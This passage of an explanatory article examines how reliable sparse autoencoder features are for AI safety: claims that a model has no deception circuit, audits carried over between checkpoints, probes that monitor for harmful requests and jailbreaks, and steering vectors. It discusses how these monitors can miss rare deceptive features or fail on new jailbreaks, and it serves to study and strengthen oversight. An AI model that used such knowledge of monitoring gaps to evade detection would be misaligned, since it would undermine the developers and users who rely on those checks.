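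| A steering vector | Its effects on behaviour, including side effects | The features or circuit that it came from |

### A complete list, or a model that will never lie

The most demanding use is to list everything a model represents. In an online discussion between the DeepMind team and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, one participant calls the hope behind this "enumerative safety". Such a list could support the claim that a model will never lie only if it included every mechanism that could lead to lying, because one missing feature could make the claim false.

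Training more SAEs would help researchers find features that only some seeds recover, but not features that no SAE can recover. If a feature has a reappearance rate of 0.20 and the seeds are independent, five SAEs would have a 33% chance of all missing it. Researchers would need 14 SAEs for a 95% chance of finding it, and 59 if its reappearance rate were 0.05.

Rare features are especially easy to miss. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. In one version, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, so it missed features in the first version largely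 because they were rare. A feature behind a dangerous but infrequent behaviour could easily be among those an SAE misses.

Barez and colleagues warn that "we found no deception circuit" is a claim only about the parts of the model that researchers examined. In one hypothetical example, an analysis covers 30% of the model's computations and the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a safety team examines the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, although a feature with a harmless description does contribute. Barez and colleagues recommend stating the limits of the search, for example that researchers found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores.

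The same standard should apply to system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. A system card could reasonably report that suppressing a feature changed the model's behaviour, because that claim doesn't depend on having found every feature. If it used the absence of a deception feature as evidence of honesty, it would need to give much more detail, including how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations and how many seeds and dictionary sizes the researchers tried. Better still, the researchers could plant a deceptive mechanism in a copy of the model and check whether the method finds it.

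### An audit of an earlier checkpoint

An audit of one checkpoint supports claims about a later one only if whatever the audit relied on survives the training in between. Stable performance is not enough to show this, because attention heads in Pythia changed function while the model's performance stayed nearly the same.

Work on chat models by Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gives some indirect evidence about SAEs. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations made their features better at detecting harmful requests. It made little difference whether the team started from those SAEs, from SAEs for the model before its chat training, or from scratch.

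The older SAEs were therefore still a useful starting point, but they needed updating for the new use. The experiment doesn't show that any particular feature survived chat training. Someone who wants to rely on an old audit should first check how much the results of its main tests vary when the model hasn't changed, then repeat those tests on the new checkpoint.

For auditing, Barez and colleagues prioritize recall, the share of real problems that a method finds. SAEs may not be the best tool for this. In the discussion with Marks, one participant mentions an auditing exercise in which semantic search was a good alternative.

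### A fixed probe on the deployed model

A probe needs much less stability. Once researchers have trained it, they can save its direction and threshold and reuse them. If it accurately detects harmful requests, it doesn't matter that another SAE would divide up the model differently. The developer does have to test the probe on the deployed model, with the kinds of input the model will receive, and again after an update.

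SAE features might make good probes, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features could be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines, mainly with Gemma-2 9B. They fitted a simple classifier to the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. For comparison, they applied five standard methods directly to the model's activations.

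They then imagined a researcher who tries every available method on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this researcher would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.

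When some training labels were wrong, the validation data were unreliable too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations and found that the SAE probe was no better. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Because the features were readable, the researchers could look for the cause. For one of the eight tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE probe's eight features included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the probe's chance of scoring a positive example above a negative one rose by 2.4 percentage points on this task and by 5.2 points on another.

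Smith and colleagues ran a test closer to a real safety use. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They kept other jailbreaks out of the training data. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the full-activation probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

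A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction had evidently lost some relevant information, which is a further problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features.

The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, that would have let a probe tell them apart without detecting harm. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probe too. The team decided to prioritize basic SAE research less, but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

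Marks objected that this kind of experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. A classifier limited to a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Someone replied in the discussion that if SAEs are meant to be useful, they should help with important tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

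Marks is right that the results don't show the features to be false. They also don't show that instability caused the poor performance, since even a perfectly stable SAE could lack what the task needs. But for monitoring a deployed model, the evidence favours a simple linear probe. The probe's success supports only the claim that it can detect harmful requests, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

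### Steering

A steering vector can change the model's behaviour as intended without coming from a stable circuit. In the CircuitSteer experiments, circuits with different connections produced similar vectors. The restricted SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained were as good at targeted edits as fully trained ones, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the features it uses are the model's own.

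The greater risk is that steering works in tests and fails on other inputs. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 research in which steering vectors often became less effective on tasks related to the ones they came from. A vector that reduces toxicity on a standard benchmark might do little about new slang or other languages. The system doesn't report the failure, because the software keeps adding the vector whether or not it works. Developers therefore need to keep checking the model's outputs and have other safeguards.

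Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other teams that used SAEs to steer models and remove dangerous knowledge from them, so researchers should compare SAEs with simpler methods here too. To test whether instability matters for steering, they could make vectors from several SAE seeds and sets of prompts, then compare the vectors' effects on the same unfamiliar inputs. If the effects agree, developers can use the vectors even if the features behind them don't match.
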